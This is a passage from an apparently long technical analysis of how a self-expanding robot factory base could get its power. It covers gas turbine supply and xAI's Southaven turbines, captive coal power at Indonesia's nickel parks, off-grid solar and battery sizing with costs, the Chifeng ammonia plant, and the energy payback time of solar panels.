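The base's last doubling, from 5 to 10 GW, would take a quarter of GE Vernova's present yearly output, not counting spares. To build its own turbines, the base would have to master the making of single-crystal blades, one of the hardest processes in manufacturing. Gas engines look like a better product for it to make, since they are mostly cast and machined iron and steel. A 10 MW engine and its generator weigh roughly 130 tonnes. At the refining base's 22 MWh a tonne, making the set would take about 2,900 MWh, which the engine could generate in twelve days. Fuel would therefore limit the base's growth long before the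 energy needed to make generators did.

### Getting power sooner

Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported in 2026 that a large turbine would take about five years to deliver and a small one 18 to 36 months. Even small turbines can take about three years from order to operation. In February 2026, GE Vernova announced an order from a Nebraska utility for two small aeroderivative turbines that together add about 100 MW, almost exactly the reference base's initial demand. Public Technologies' *GE Vernova secures contract to supply gas turbines for Lincoln Electric System* (2026) gives 2029 as the year they start operating.

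Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found data-centre developers turning to generators on truck trailers, refurbished industrial turbines and a maker of cruise-ship engines. One developer that could not get enough conventional turbines placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industries, reports that Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. It also reports that Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300 to 500 MW of 0.5 MW gas generators, so each deal covers 600 to 1,000 engines. A 100 MW base could start with about 230 of these generators, including spares, and add more in small steps. That many engines would need a lot of maintenance, but this might be less of a burden for a base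 full of robots than for an ordinary operator.

These buyers are competing for the same limited stock. A private group could probably find 100 MW of capacity within a year or two if it paid well, but one that needed several gigawatts would be bidding against some of the richest companies in the world.

### xAI at Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, shows how quickly a buyer with enough money can move. In the summer of 2024 it began running turbines on trailers at Colossus, its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, because the grid could not yet supply enough power. By the following spring the site had about 35 turbines with a combined capacity of around 420 MW. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15, with a capacity of 247 MW. Colossus also uses grid power, so the turbines are behind-the-meter, but the site is not off-grid.

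For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It started with 18 in August 2025. According to a court complaint described in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the site had at least 27 by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports 46 in May and 69 by the end of July. The number of turbines nearly quadrupled in less than a year, doubling about every six months. If the later turbines were about as large as the first 27, the site had more than 1.2 GW of temporary capacity by July.

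xAI ran these turbines without air-pollution permits. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed none, because the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that turbines of this kind did need permits. Thermal drone images in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* showed 15 unpermitted units running at Southaven after that.

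In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for xAI's permanent 1.2 GW plant in Southaven, which will have 41 turbines, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. At full output and 40 percent efficiency, it would burn about 240 million cubic feet of gas a day. The site covers 114 acres, or less than half a square kilometre, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

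Supply problems delayed even xAI's permanent turbines, so the company asked to keep some of its temporary ones longer. Rozier reports that a state order of 30 July allowed 13 of the 69 to stay past their 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. xAI agreed to start removing units on 18 August, and the newest must stop running by 14 July 2027.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the temporary turbines in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. As Stan explains, the judge accepted that xAI had been told the regulator's position but held that the court was not bound by it, and ruled that the turbines do not count as exempt "mobile sources". She has not yet decided on penalties or ordered any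 turbine to stop.

The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer all asked the court to dismiss the suit against xAI, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the turbines power AI that supports military operations, as Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit* reports. On 19 October, the court refused the department's attempt to end the case. In a separate claim, the department asked for a declaration that it has the power to end such suits, according to Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

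Southaven is good evidence that a private company can install more than ten times the reference base's starting power in about a year. It is mixed evidence about what a group without political support could do. A hostile regulator could have ordered xAI to shut down the turbines in the first month, and without a permit xAI would have had a weak defence. But most of the federal help came in June 2026, after the site already had dozens of turbines. Until then xAI had relied mainly on a state agency's generous reading of its own rules, and it added turbines without notifying the agency. Lawsuits are also slow. The NAACP took more than six months to defeat the motion to dismiss, long enough for a base that doubles every six months to double.

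The company still depended on a gas pipeline and used its power to run computers it had bought from others, so Southaven shows little about whether a factory network could grow on its own power.

### Indonesia's nickel parks

Indonesia offers a better example of heavy industry growing this way. Its nickel parks are huge industrial estates where electric furnaces smelt ore for stainless steel, and other plants make battery materials. Several are on islands whose public grids were far too small to supply them, so the developers built captive coal power plants beside the smelters.

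The first large one, Morowali on the island of Sulawesi, is a joint venture led by the Chinese steelmaker Tsingshan. Its first smelter opened in 2015 with two 65 MW coal units, close to the reference base's starting size. Within about a decade the park had several gigawatts of coal power, having doubled its capacity four or five times, or once every two to two and a half years. Tsingshan and its partners then built a similar park at Weda Bay in North Maluku, where production began in 2020 and planned capacity reached about 3.8 GW. Across Indonesia, captive coal capacity grew from about 1.4 GW in 2013 to nearly 11 GW in 2023, though that total includes plants at aluminium smelters and other factories.

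Coal's big advantage for an isolated site is that it can be stored in a pile. At 35 percent efficiency, a 100 MW plant burns about 1,300 tonnes of typical Indonesian coal a day, so a month's supply is about 40,000 tonnes. A gas plant has no cheap way to store that much energy. But coal plants take longer to build than gas plants and need boilers, ash dumps and cooling water. At 10 GW, the base would burn 130,000 tonnes a day, nearly two large shiploads.

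The parks are closer than Southaven to a self-expanding robot base, because they run smelters and add power plants and factories together. But Chinese manufacturers supplied most of their boilers, turbines and furnaces, and the parks employ tens of thousands of people. Their doubling time therefore shows how fast human workers can expand a site with imported equipment. Robots might build faster, but a base that also had to make the equipment could easily expand more slowly.

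The parks also grew with state support. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020, which pushed foreign companies to smelt the ore in the country. A 2022 presidential regulation restricted new coal plants but exempted those serving industries that process the country's minerals. Chinese state banks financed much of the construction. The government also limits how much ore the mines may dig each year, so it can slow the smelters without interfering with their power supply. A private group could build similar power plants, but it would still need a government willing to grant it access to the ore, the land and the port.

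## Solar panels and batteries without a grid

A solar-powered base needs no fuel supplier, but its panels and batteries have to keep the factories running every night, in bad weather and through winter.

### Sizing a plant hour by hour

Engineers size such a plant by simulating every hour of at least one year. They start with the load L in megawatts, a trial panel capacity P in megawatts and a trial battery capacity B in megawatt-hours. From a weather record they calculate c, the fraction of rated power that the panels produce each hour after losses to heat, dirt and wiring. The calculation for one hour has four steps.

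1. The panels produce P × c.
2. If that is more than L, the surplus charges the battery. About 5 percent is lost on the way in, so the battery gains 0.95 × (P × c − L), until it holds B. Any further surplus goes to waste.
3. If the panels produce less than L, the battery covers the gap. It loses another 5 percent on the way out, so its charge falls by (L − P × c) / 0.95.
4. If the battery runs out, the rest of the gap is unmet load.

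Reliability is 1 − (the year's unmet load) / (8,760 × L). The engineer repeats the simulation with other values of P and B, then picks the cheapest pair that reaches the target reliability.

Suppose the 100 MW reference base has 600 MW of panels and a 1,700 MWh battery, in a desert where the panels' capacity factor is 22 percent. On an ordinary day the panels produce about 3,170 MWh. The base uses 900 MWh directly over nine sunny hours and 1,500 MWh from the battery over the other fifteen. Battery losses raise the total it needs to about 2,570 MWh, which leaves 600 MWh to spare.

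If thick cloud cuts the next day's output to a third, or 1,060 MWh, the panels can still run the factories through the day, but they add only about 150 MWh to a battery that the previous night nearly emptied. The battery starts the second night with about 270 MWh and runs out after two and a half hours, even though the design has 600 MWh to spare on an ordinary day.

### Why the last few percent cost most

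A battery that covers the night is used almost every day, so its cost is spread over thousands of uses. One kept for rare dark weeks costs the same per megawatt-hour of capacity but is barely used for most of the year. The table assumes that batteries cost $120 per kilowatt-hour and last 20 years, and it ignores interest.

| What the battery covers | Capacity for a 100 MW load | Cost | Uses a year | Cost per MWh delivered |
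|---|---|---|---|---|
| One desert night | 1,700 MWh | $0.2 billion | 350 | $19 |
| A week of thick cloud in the desert | 10,000 MWh extra | $1.2 billion | 2 | $3,000 |
| A northern winter | 170,000 MWh | $20 billion | 1 | $6,000 |

The winter row describes a cloudy site at about the latitude of England, where panels average roughly 11 percent of their rated power over the year but only 5.5 percent from October to February. A 1,000 MW solar farm there would produce more energy in a year than the base uses, but would still leave it 45 MW short, on average, for those five months.

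*24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a study for the International Renewable Energy Agency, found the same rise in cost for a 100 MW solar plant in Las Vegas. The study set a constant load equal to the plant's average output over the year and used a program to find the cheapest equipment for each level of reliability. The plant's raw output cost about $43 per MWh. With only batteries added, the plant could meet 80 percent of the load for less than $80 per MWh, but the cost rose steeply beyond about 86 percent, a rise the study calls a "battery wall".

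Adding panels is a cheaper way past this limit, because panels produce some power even on cloudy days and recharge the battery faster afterwards. With 62 MW more panels and 592 MWh of batteries, the plant could meet 95 percent of the load for $113 per MWh.

Dardour and colleagues also compared solar projects across China and the United States, under identical cost assumptions, to see which features of the weather made steady power expensive. The energy shortfall during the year's worst dark spell mattered most, followed by the length of the longest spell, while average sunshine explained little of the difference in cost. Planners should therefore choose a base's site by its worst dark spells. They should check many years of weather, since the study used only 2019 and another year could easily contain a longer spell.

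Hydrogen storage might cover the winter more cheaply than batteries. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes making hydrogen with surplus solar power and storing it in underground salt caverns. For a 1 GW data centre, it estimates a saving of $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. Caverns cost little per unit of energy stored, but the base would have to be near a suitable salt deposit, and converting electricity to hydrogen and back loses more than half the energy.

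### Ember's study of round-the-clock solar

*Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the energy think tank Ember, estimates that 5 kW of fixed solar panels and a 17 kWh battery can supply a steady 1 kW on an average day in Las Vegas. Its estimate for a whole year uses 6 kW of panels and the same battery.

Its model applies that design, scaled up to a 1 GW load, to twelve cities, using weather data from 2005 to 2023. Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run ‘close to 24/365’* (2025) bases the battery's size on winter nights at middle latitudes, which last around 15 hours. Operators avoid fully charging or draining a battery, so 15 hours of supply needs about 17 hours of capacity.

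| City | Share of hours with full power |
|---|---|
| Muscat | 99% |
| Las Vegas | 97% |
| Mexico City, Johannesburg | At least 95% |
| Hyderabad, Madrid, Buenos Aires | 80–95% |
| Birmingham, England | 62% |

The figures for the middle group come from Electrek's *Batteries are so cheap now solar power doesn't sleep* (2025). Clouds cause more of the shortfall than nights do. Even on the cloudiest day in Muscat, the system ran at full power for 18 hours. The system falls short in Madrid on some days from November to January, and in Hyderabad during the summer monsoon.

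Ember put the cost in Las Vegas at $104 per MWh, compared with $41 for solar power used only as it is produced. The estimate used average world prices for 2024, including $165 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember* notes that this battery price left out construction and grid connection. An off-grid base wouldn't need the grid connection but would still have to pay for construction.

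At 97 percent, a site would lack full power for about 260 hours a year, many of them clustered in winter. The percentages also describe average conditions over 19 years, so some years would be worse. Ember says that supplying exactly 100 percent would usually be uneconomic even in the sunniest places, and that the best value for many users may lie between 60 and 90 percent. That range suits a factory that can buy the rest of its power from a grid, but an off-grid base has to generate the rest itself or go without.

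### Off-grid solar for American data centres

A 2024 study by staff at the payments company Stripe, the software firm Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids added gas generators to the design, modelling thousands of combinations of panels, batteries and gas. The data centres it looked at could tolerate some interruptions, so they are a reasonable stand-in for a machining base.

Its members reported in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* that a system that got 44 percent of its energy from the sun cost almost the same as one that ran entirely on gas. Raising the solar share to 90 percent added $23 per MWh. They estimated that, with streamlined approvals, a well-planned project could go from concept to operation in 12 to 18 months, and that the American Southwest had land for more than 1,200 GW of such data centres.

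*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) gives the areas in the study's layout for a 500 MW site: 51 square kilometres (19.7 square miles) for the panels, 0.3 square kilometres for the batteries and 0.1 for the gas plant. At the same ratio, the reference base would need about 10 square kilometres of panels to get 90 percent of its energy from the sun.

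Both works come partly from people with a commercial interest in the idea. Scale Microgrids builds this kind of system, Paces sells software for finding sites, and Reinhardt works at a company that wants to supply the analytics. But Reinhardt acknowledged in August 2025 that he knew of no data centre running this way, and he warned that the software for coordinating some five million panels did not yet exist. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes a much smaller off-grid project that the data-centre company Crusoe built with the battery recycler Redwood Materials.

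### What the equipment costs in 2026

Both studies used prices that are now out of date. Dardour and colleagues published cost tables in 2026 with installed prices for 2025.

| | China | World average | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm, per kW | $530 | $658 | $978 |
| Four-hour battery, per kWh | $62 | $171 | $192 |

A battery built beside a solar farm costs about 30 percent less than these figures, because the two share a construction crew and electrical works. That brings the world average to about $120 per kilowatt-hour, close to Ember's late-2025 estimate of $125 for a complete project. pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) cautions that tariffs and domestic-content rules make Ember's number too low for the United States.

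In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned company Masdar is developing a plant with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a steady 1 GW to the grid. Dardour and colleagues put its capital cost at $5.94 billion. At the world-average prices above, the same plant would cost $5.7 billion, so those prices look realistic for a large project in a sunny country.

Battery costs fell by about 45 percent in 2025 according to an Ember estimate reported by Argus Media, and by about 30 percent according to a separate report on renewable costs (Dardour and Zamora, 2026). Batteries account for a little under half of the $104 per MWh in Ember's Las Vegas case, so cutting their cost by 30 to 45 percent would bring the total down to between $80 and $90. Further savings will probably come mostly from batteries too, since Dardour and Zamora find that the cost of solar power has begun to level off.

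The data-centre study also needs adjusting because gas has become more expensive. Dardour and colleagues report a record $102 per MWh for new combined-cycle gas plants in the United States, only $11 less than for their Las Vegas solar system at 95 percent reliability. The solar figure excludes backup for the other 5 percent, and a small off-grid gas plant would have different costs from a utility's. Even so, solar's $23 premium from 2024 has probably shrunk.

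### The reference base in a desert and in the north

The designs below use $660 per kilowatt for panels, $120 per kilowatt-hour for batteries and $1,700 per kilowatt for gas turbines, the price used earlier for a simple-cycle plant. They assume 50 MW of panels per square kilometre, as does *Solar and batteries can power the world* (Brown, 2026). The sizes in the first column come from Ember's results. Those in the other two columns are rough estimates from monthly sunshine, so a real project would need the full hourly simulation.

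| For a 100 MW load | Desert, no backup | Desert with gas backup | Cloudy north with gas backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 600 MW | 500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Batteries | 1,700 MWh | 1,400 MWh | 1,700 MWh |
| Gas turbines | None | 125 MW | 150 MW |
| Demand met by solar | 97% | About 90% | About 75% |
| Land for panels | 12 km² | 10 km² | 20 km² |
| Capital cost | $600 million | $710 million | $1.1 billion |

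At American prices, the desert plant without backup would cost about $820 million. Land adds $6 million, for 12 square kilometres of desert at $5,000 a hectare.

The northern site would have twice as many panels as the desert site with backup but would burn two and a half times as much gas. In December, its panels would average only about 3 percent of their rated power, or 30 MW, so it would burn around 70 percent as much gas that month as a base with no panels. It would also need a pipeline almost as large as that base's.

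Brown's world map of costs shows the same divide. He calculates the cheapest mix of panels and batteries for more than 9,000 locations, using weather from 2011 and prices expected in 2030. In places where 80 percent of the world's people live, solar and batteries could supply 90 percent of a constant load, with a fuel-burning backup supplying the rest, for a total of less than €80 per MWh. Most of the expensive places are in the far north, where the last 1 to 5 percent of the load is especially hard to supply. Wind turbines would help there, because northern winds are stronger in winter.

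Without backup, a 10 GW desert base would need 60 GW of panels and 170 GWh of batteries, which would cost about $60 billion. The batteries would equal about two thirds of the capacity installed worldwide in 2025, based on Ember's total as reported by Argus Media. The panels would cover 1,200 square kilometres, about the area of the city of Los Angeles. By comparison, xAI's permanent 1.2 GW gas plant in Southaven takes up less than half a square kilometre.

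### Covering the shortfall

The desert base without backup doesn't have enough power for 3 percent of the year. Its owner could add panels, install generators or let the factories slow down.

Adding panels is an expensive way to cover dark days. If cloud cuts output to a third, the base needs about 1,460 MW of panels to get through a full day and night, 860 MW more than it has. The extra panels would cost $570 million and take up another 17 square kilometres. Enough extra batteries for one such day would cost about $180 million, so panels become cheaper only when a dark spell lasts more than three days. In the north, the base would need 3,300 MW of panels to match its average demand in December, and about twice that to keep running through a week with half the usual December sun.

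Generators can cover any period of low sunlight as long as they have fuel. Brown calculates that a generator able to carry the whole load adds €11.50 to every megawatt-hour the site uses, even if it never runs. Fuel adds another €0.60 for each percent of the year's demand that the generator supplies. If it supplies 10 percent, fuel adds €6 per megawatt-hour, on top of the €11.50 for the generator itself. Brown assumes a generator price of €1,000 per kilowatt. Turbines now cost more, at about $210 million for five 25 MW units, so the generator would make up an even larger share of the total.

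For a group that wants independence, how little fuel the base needs matters more than the fuel's price. The missing 3 percent equals 11 days a year at full power, which takes about 6.6 million litres of diesel. One tank 30 metres across and 10 metres high could hold all of it, so the desert base could fill up once a year and need no pipeline, unlike a base running entirely on gas. At 10 GW it would need a hundred such tanks, as many as a large oil terminal has.

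Solar power with backup still costs much more to build than gas alone. Six gas turbines without panels would cost about $255 million, $455 million less than the desert plant with gas backup. The desert plant would save about $27 million a year in pipeline gas, so it would take 17 years to recoup the extra cost. If trucked gas cost three times as much, it would take less than six. A base beside a pipeline would therefore grow faster by buying turbines, provided they were available and the gas supply were reliable.

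The factories could also stop when power runs short. A base that makes machinery from purchased metal can do this safely, because weather forecasts usually give a day's warning, but stopping leaves expensive equipment idle. If a machine tool that draws 10 kW costs $150,000, the base's machining equipment costs about $800 million. Adding 10,000 robots at $30,000 each and 10,000 AI processors at $40,000 each brings the total to about $1.5 billion, excluding buildings.

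The base could make up for losing 3 percent of its operating time by building 3 percent more factory and power supply for about $65 million, less than a third of the cost of backup turbines. A base that also smelts aluminium and makes chips has to keep about 23 MW running, and two 25 MW turbines would back up that load for about $85 million.

Stopping production makes less sense in the north. A base that lost a quarter of its output would need a third more factory capacity, panels and batteries to make up for it, costing nearly $800 million. Backup turbines there cost $255 million plus fuel.

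A more radical plan would drop the batteries and run the factories only by day. A machine that draws one watt around the clock needs about 17 watt-hours of battery, which costs $2. Without the battery, it would run for only about eight sunny hours a day, so the owner would need three machines for the same output. The two extra machines are cheaper than the battery only if each costs less than about $1 per watt it draws.

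Few machines are that cheap. The machine tool above costs $15 per watt, and an AI processor costs more than $20. Electric heaters are easily cheap enough, and so are Chinese-made electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A base should therefore run its expensive equipment through the night on batteries, and heat materials or make hydrogen when there is surplus solar power. At the desert site, the heaters and electrolysers could use some of the 600 MWh that would otherwise be wasted on an ordinary day.

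### The ammonia plant at Chifeng

Envision, a Chinese maker of wind turbines and batteries, has built a large ammonia plant near Chifeng in Inner Mongolia that adjusts its operation to the available power in this way. Electrolysers make hydrogen, and a reactor combines it with nitrogen from the air to make the ammonia, which is used in fertiliser and could also serve as a fuel.

Ma's *World's largest green hydrogen-ammonia project starts operations in Inner Mongolia* reports that the project's first phase can make 320,000 tonnes of ammonia a year and runs without the national grid. Envision plans to expand the site to 1.52 million tonnes a year. Global Neighbours' *Potentially Disruptive Green Ammonia Project Officially Starts Production* puts the power supply at 1.43 GW of wind and solar capacity, with 680 MWh of storage.

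Making ammonia this way takes about 10 MWh a tonne, so full production would use an average of about 365 MW, more than three times the reference base's starting load. The wind and solar farms would need a combined capacity factor of about 26 percent, which is plausible for a windy, sunny region but leaves little room for waste. The batteries could supply that average load for less than two hours, compared with 17 hours in Ember's design.

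The plant needs so little storage because it changes its output with the weather. Radars detect wind and cloud movements kilometres away, and a control system then raises or lowers the plant's power use. The managers also chose not to rely on large hydrogen tanks. The director of the hydrogen plant told Peking University that such storage is expensive and produces nothing. Wind power also reduces the need for storage because the wind often blows at night.

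Chifeng also has to keep its own frequency steady, which an islanded gas plant does with heavy spinning shafts. Njovu (2025), in *Envision*, reports that the site uses "grid-forming" batteries. Their electronics set the frequency of the alternating current instead of following a larger grid's, and they can respond to a change in load within a fraction of a second. A solar-powered factory base would need the same equipment.

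The plant's operating record is short. Envision sent out its first tank of ammonia on 8 July 2025. Two days later, Envision Energy (2025) announced that the plant was officially in service and "now delivering" 320,000 tons a year, with exports to begin in the fourth quarter. The plant had only just opened, so this figure is its capacity, not a year's measured output. Mission Possible Partnership, an alliance that promotes low-carbon industry, calls the site fully off-grid and says that it became fully operational that month. Most of the public evidence comes from Envision. Monthly output figures, and especially figures for calm winter weeks, would make it much easier to judge how well the system works.

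Chifeng is good evidence that a company can build an off-grid renewable supply larger than the reference base's first 100 MW and run heavy industry on it. It is weaker evidence that such a supply could run a factory full of robots and machine tools, because Chifeng's main load is equipment cheap enough to leave idle when wind and sun are low. A robot factory would need roughly ten times as many hours of storage as Chifeng, and every additional battery and panel takes energy to make.

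## What energy payback time measures and where it stands

Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce as much energy as it took to make. A base that builds its own solar panels can grow faster if their payback time is shorter. Published values for solar are now about a year. However, analysts designed the measure to compare panels with power stations on a grid, so an off-grid base needs a different calculation.

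### The formula

Analysts work in primary energy, which is the energy in fuel before a power station or furnace burns it. The standard formula is:

payback time = embodied energy ÷ (yearly output ÷ grid efficiency − yearly operating energy)

Grid efficiency is the share of fuel energy that the grid's power stations turn into electricity. Dividing the panels' output by this share gives the fuel energy those stations would have used to make the same electricity. Operating energy covers cleaning and repairs, and is tiny for solar.

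One kilowatt of panels in central Europe produces about 1,000 kWh a year. A power station that is 35 percent efficient would burn about 2,860 kWh of fuel to generate the same amount. If making and installing the panels also took 2,860 kWh of primary energy, their energy payback time is one year.

The result depends on the grid's efficiency as well as the panels. On a grid with 50 percent efficiency, the same output would replace only 2,000 kWh of fuel, and the payback time would be 1.4 years.

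### From quartz to an installed panel

*Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS), gives the most detailed public figures for each step. It draws on assessments of 83 factories, 82 of them in China.

Production starts in an arc furnace, where coke, charcoal and other forms of carbon remove the oxygen from quartz and leave silicon that is 98 to 99 percent pure. This takes 12 kWh of electricity per kilogram, and the carbon contains roughly another 14 kWh. A chemical plant then turns the silicon into a gas and purifies it into polysilicon, using 52.7 kWh of electricity and 5.9 kWh of heat per kilogram. For the newer granule process, IEA PVPS gives 10.8 kWh of electricity and 6.7 kWh of heat. That is well below InfoLink's total of 30 to 34 kWh, so the IEA PVPS figure may leave out some of the energy used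 to make the feed gas.

Manufacturers next melt the polysilicon and slowly pull out a single cylindrical crystal, or ingot, which takes 13.1 kWh per kilogram. Trimming the ingot into square bricks removes nearly half its weight, and the scrap goes back into the melt. Diamond-coated wires slice the bricks into wafers 0.13 millimetres thick, using 2.3 kWh per square metre.

Manufacturers turn the wafers into solar cells by etching, coating and heating them, then printing metal contacts on them. For TOPCon cells, the design that now dominates the market, this takes 16.6 to 19.9 kWh per square metre, according to *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026). Wiring the cells together and sealing them behind glass takes about 3 kWh more.

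The table adds up these steps for one square metre of finished panel, rated at 232 watts, and includes the materials and equipment needed to install it in a solar farm.

| Per square metre of panel | Electricity (kWh) | Fuel and heat (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting quartz into silicon | 6 | 7 |
| Purifying it into polysilicon | 21 | 3 |
| Growing crystals and slicing wafers | 12 | 0 |
| Making cells | 17 | 0 |
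| Assembling the panel | 3 | 0 |
| Glass | 0 | 20 |
| Aluminium frame | 15 | 6 |
| Plastics, copper, chemicals and gases | 6 | 27 |
| Steel mounting | 0 | 52 |
| Cables, inverters, transformers and installation | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 125 |

The first five rows come from the factory data, with a tenth of the polysilicon coming from the granule process. The glass and aluminium rows multiply the weights in the inventory, about 10 kg of glass and 1.1 kg of aluminium, by the energy needed to make each kilogram. The last three rows are rougher estimates and assume 8 kg of new steel per square metre. Much of the energy counted for the plastics is the energy content of the oil and gas they are made from.

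The total is about 930 kWh per kilowatt of panels, or 1,650 kWh of primary energy if the electricity is counted as the fuel a 35 percent efficient grid would burn to generate it.

Making the steel mounting frames takes about as much energy as all the steps from quartz to wafer combined. A base that made the frames from melted scrap would use 22 kWh per square metre instead of 52, which would save more energy than switching all its polysilicon to the granule process.

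The factory data have two weaknesses. Manufacturers submitted them for French solar tenders, which reward low carbon emissions, so IEA PVPS warns that the data may be skewed towards cleaner supply chains. The electricity figure for cells, the second largest in the table, comes from a study of manufacturing costs in 2018 rather than from the factories.

### Published values and why they have fallen

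Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems publishes the most widely quoted values. In the July 2026 edition of its *Photovoltaics Report*, Philipps and Warmuth (2026) put the payback time at about one year, depending on location. In an earlier edition, cited in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), a Chinese-made rooftop system with 19.9 percent efficient panels had a payback time of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

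The type of panel matters less. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives payback times for a European rooftop of 1.2 years for both single-crystal and multi-crystal silicon, 1.3 years for copper indium selenide, and 0.9 years for cadmium telluride. The last two are thin-film panels, which carry a very thin layer of semiconductor on glass. Cadmium telluride panels avoid the energy used to grow crystals, but they need tellurium, which comes mainly as a by-product of copper refining. Its supply depends on how much copper the world refines, so a base that kept doubling could not count on it.

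Payback times have fallen mainly because manufacturers use less silicon per watt. The previous (2020) edition of the IEA PVPS inventory was based on wafers 0.17 millimetres thick and 595 grams of silicon per square metre of wafer, including silicon lost as dust in sawing, according to figures reproduced by the Global Electronics Council (2024). The figure in the 2026 edition is 411 grams. The electricity used for slicing has also fallen by more than half, from 4.9 to 2.3 kWh per square metre.

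Factories also reuse more of their own silicon scrap than they did when the inventory's last edition came out. Matthias Stucki, who helped compile the inventory, told pv magazine that this change stood out (*IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments*, 2026). Scrap now makes up 48 percent of the silicon that goes into an ingot. Because it is already pure, preparing a kilogram takes only about 0.25 kWh. Without scrap, each square metre of panel would need 0.84 kg of new polysilicon instead of 0.44 kg, and about 20 kWh more electricity.

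Philipps and Warmuth report that the efficiency of commercial silicon panels has risen from about 17 percent to just under 25 percent in ten years. The same area of glass, aluminium and steel therefore supports almost 50 percent more power. But the newer cells seem to take more energy to make. IEA PVPS gives 9.7 kWh per square metre for the older PERC design, little more than half the figure for the newer TOPCon.

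The totals in the table imply an even shorter payback than the published values. If each kilowatt of panels produces 1,000 kWh a year, 1,650 kWh of primary energy takes 0.58 years to repay. Carbon emissions offer a rough check. Stucki calculates that a rooftop system in central Europe causes 19.7 grams of emissions for each kilowatt-hour it produces over 30 years, or about 530 kg per kilowatt of panels. Burning coal containing about 1,560 kWh of energy would release the same amount. That is close to the 1,650 kWh above, although the emissions figure describes rooftop systems and not every factory runs on coal.

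Some of the gap between 0.58 years and one year probably exists because the published values rely on older data. The table also leaves out some things that lengthen payback, such as factory buildings, long-distance shipping and panels that fail early. The true value for central Europe is therefore likely between the two.

### Converting payback to electricity

An off-grid solar farm with a payback time of one year may need more than a year to power the manufacture of its own replacement. The standard formula counts 1 kWh of solar electricity as 2.86 kWh of fuel. This makes sense on a grid, where solar power lets a power station save fuel that a glassworks could burn instead. An off-grid base has no power station fuel to save, and a simple electric heater produces only 1 kWh of heat from each kWh of electricity.

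Suppose a solar farm produces 100 kWh a year and has a published payback time of one year, calculated with a grid efficiency of 35 percent. Its embodied energy is then 100 / 0.35 = 286 kWh of primary energy. If half of this is fuel burned for heat, the factories used 143 kWh of heat, and power stations burned the other 143 kWh to supply them with 50 kWh of electricity. A base that replaced the heat with electricity one for one would need 50 + 143 = 193 kWh of electricity, and the farm would take 1.9 years to produce that much.

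The general formula is:

payback in electricity = published payback × (1 − h + h × r ÷ grid efficiency)

Here h is the share of the embodied primary energy that is fuel for heat, and r is the electricity needed to replace each unit of that fuel.

Binder is still right that embodied-energy figures overstate what an all-electric base needs. In this example, the base needs 193 kWh instead of the 286 kWh in the primary-energy total. But the calculated payback time is too short for such a base, because the formula scales up yearly output even more than embodied energy.

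Better heating equipment lowers r. A gas furnace loses much of its heat up the chimney, so an electric furnace can often do the same job with less energy. Heat pumps move heat from a cooler place to a warmer one and can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. They work well only up to about 150 °C, so they can heat chemical baths, dry materials and supply some of the heat in a polysilicon plant, but they can't melt glass or smelt metal. The table applies these options to the example, assuming heat pumps could supply a third of the heat.

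| How the base supplies heat | r | Payback in electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electric heaters, one for one | 1.0 | 1.9 years |
| Heat pumps for a third, heaters for the rest | 0.78 | 1.6 years |
| Electric furnaces that use 30 percent less energy | 0.7 | 1.5 years |
| Heat pumps for a third, better furnaces for the rest | 0.58 | 1.3 years |
| Gas burned directly | 0 | 0.5 years, plus the gas |

Burning gas directly for heat gives by far the shortest payback in electricity. It also uses less gas than running electric heaters from a turbine, which would waste more than half of the gas's energy. But making solar farms with an average output of 100 MW would still take about 1,250 GWh of gas, as much as the reference base's turbines would use in seven months.

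Electricity can't replace all the fuel. The carbon in a silicon furnace removes oxygen as well as supplying energy, and the oil and gas used to make plastics become part of the panel. A base without fossil fuel would need charcoal, hydrogen or other substitutes, which also take energy to produce.

The half-and-half split in the example is also only illustrative. In the solar farm described earlier, fuel makes up about a third of the primary energy, so the payback in electricity is about 1.6 times the standard value. The next table shows both measures for that farm at different sites. The national figures use average yearly output from IEA PVPS for large solar plants, and the desert row uses the 22 percent capacity factor assumed for the reference base.

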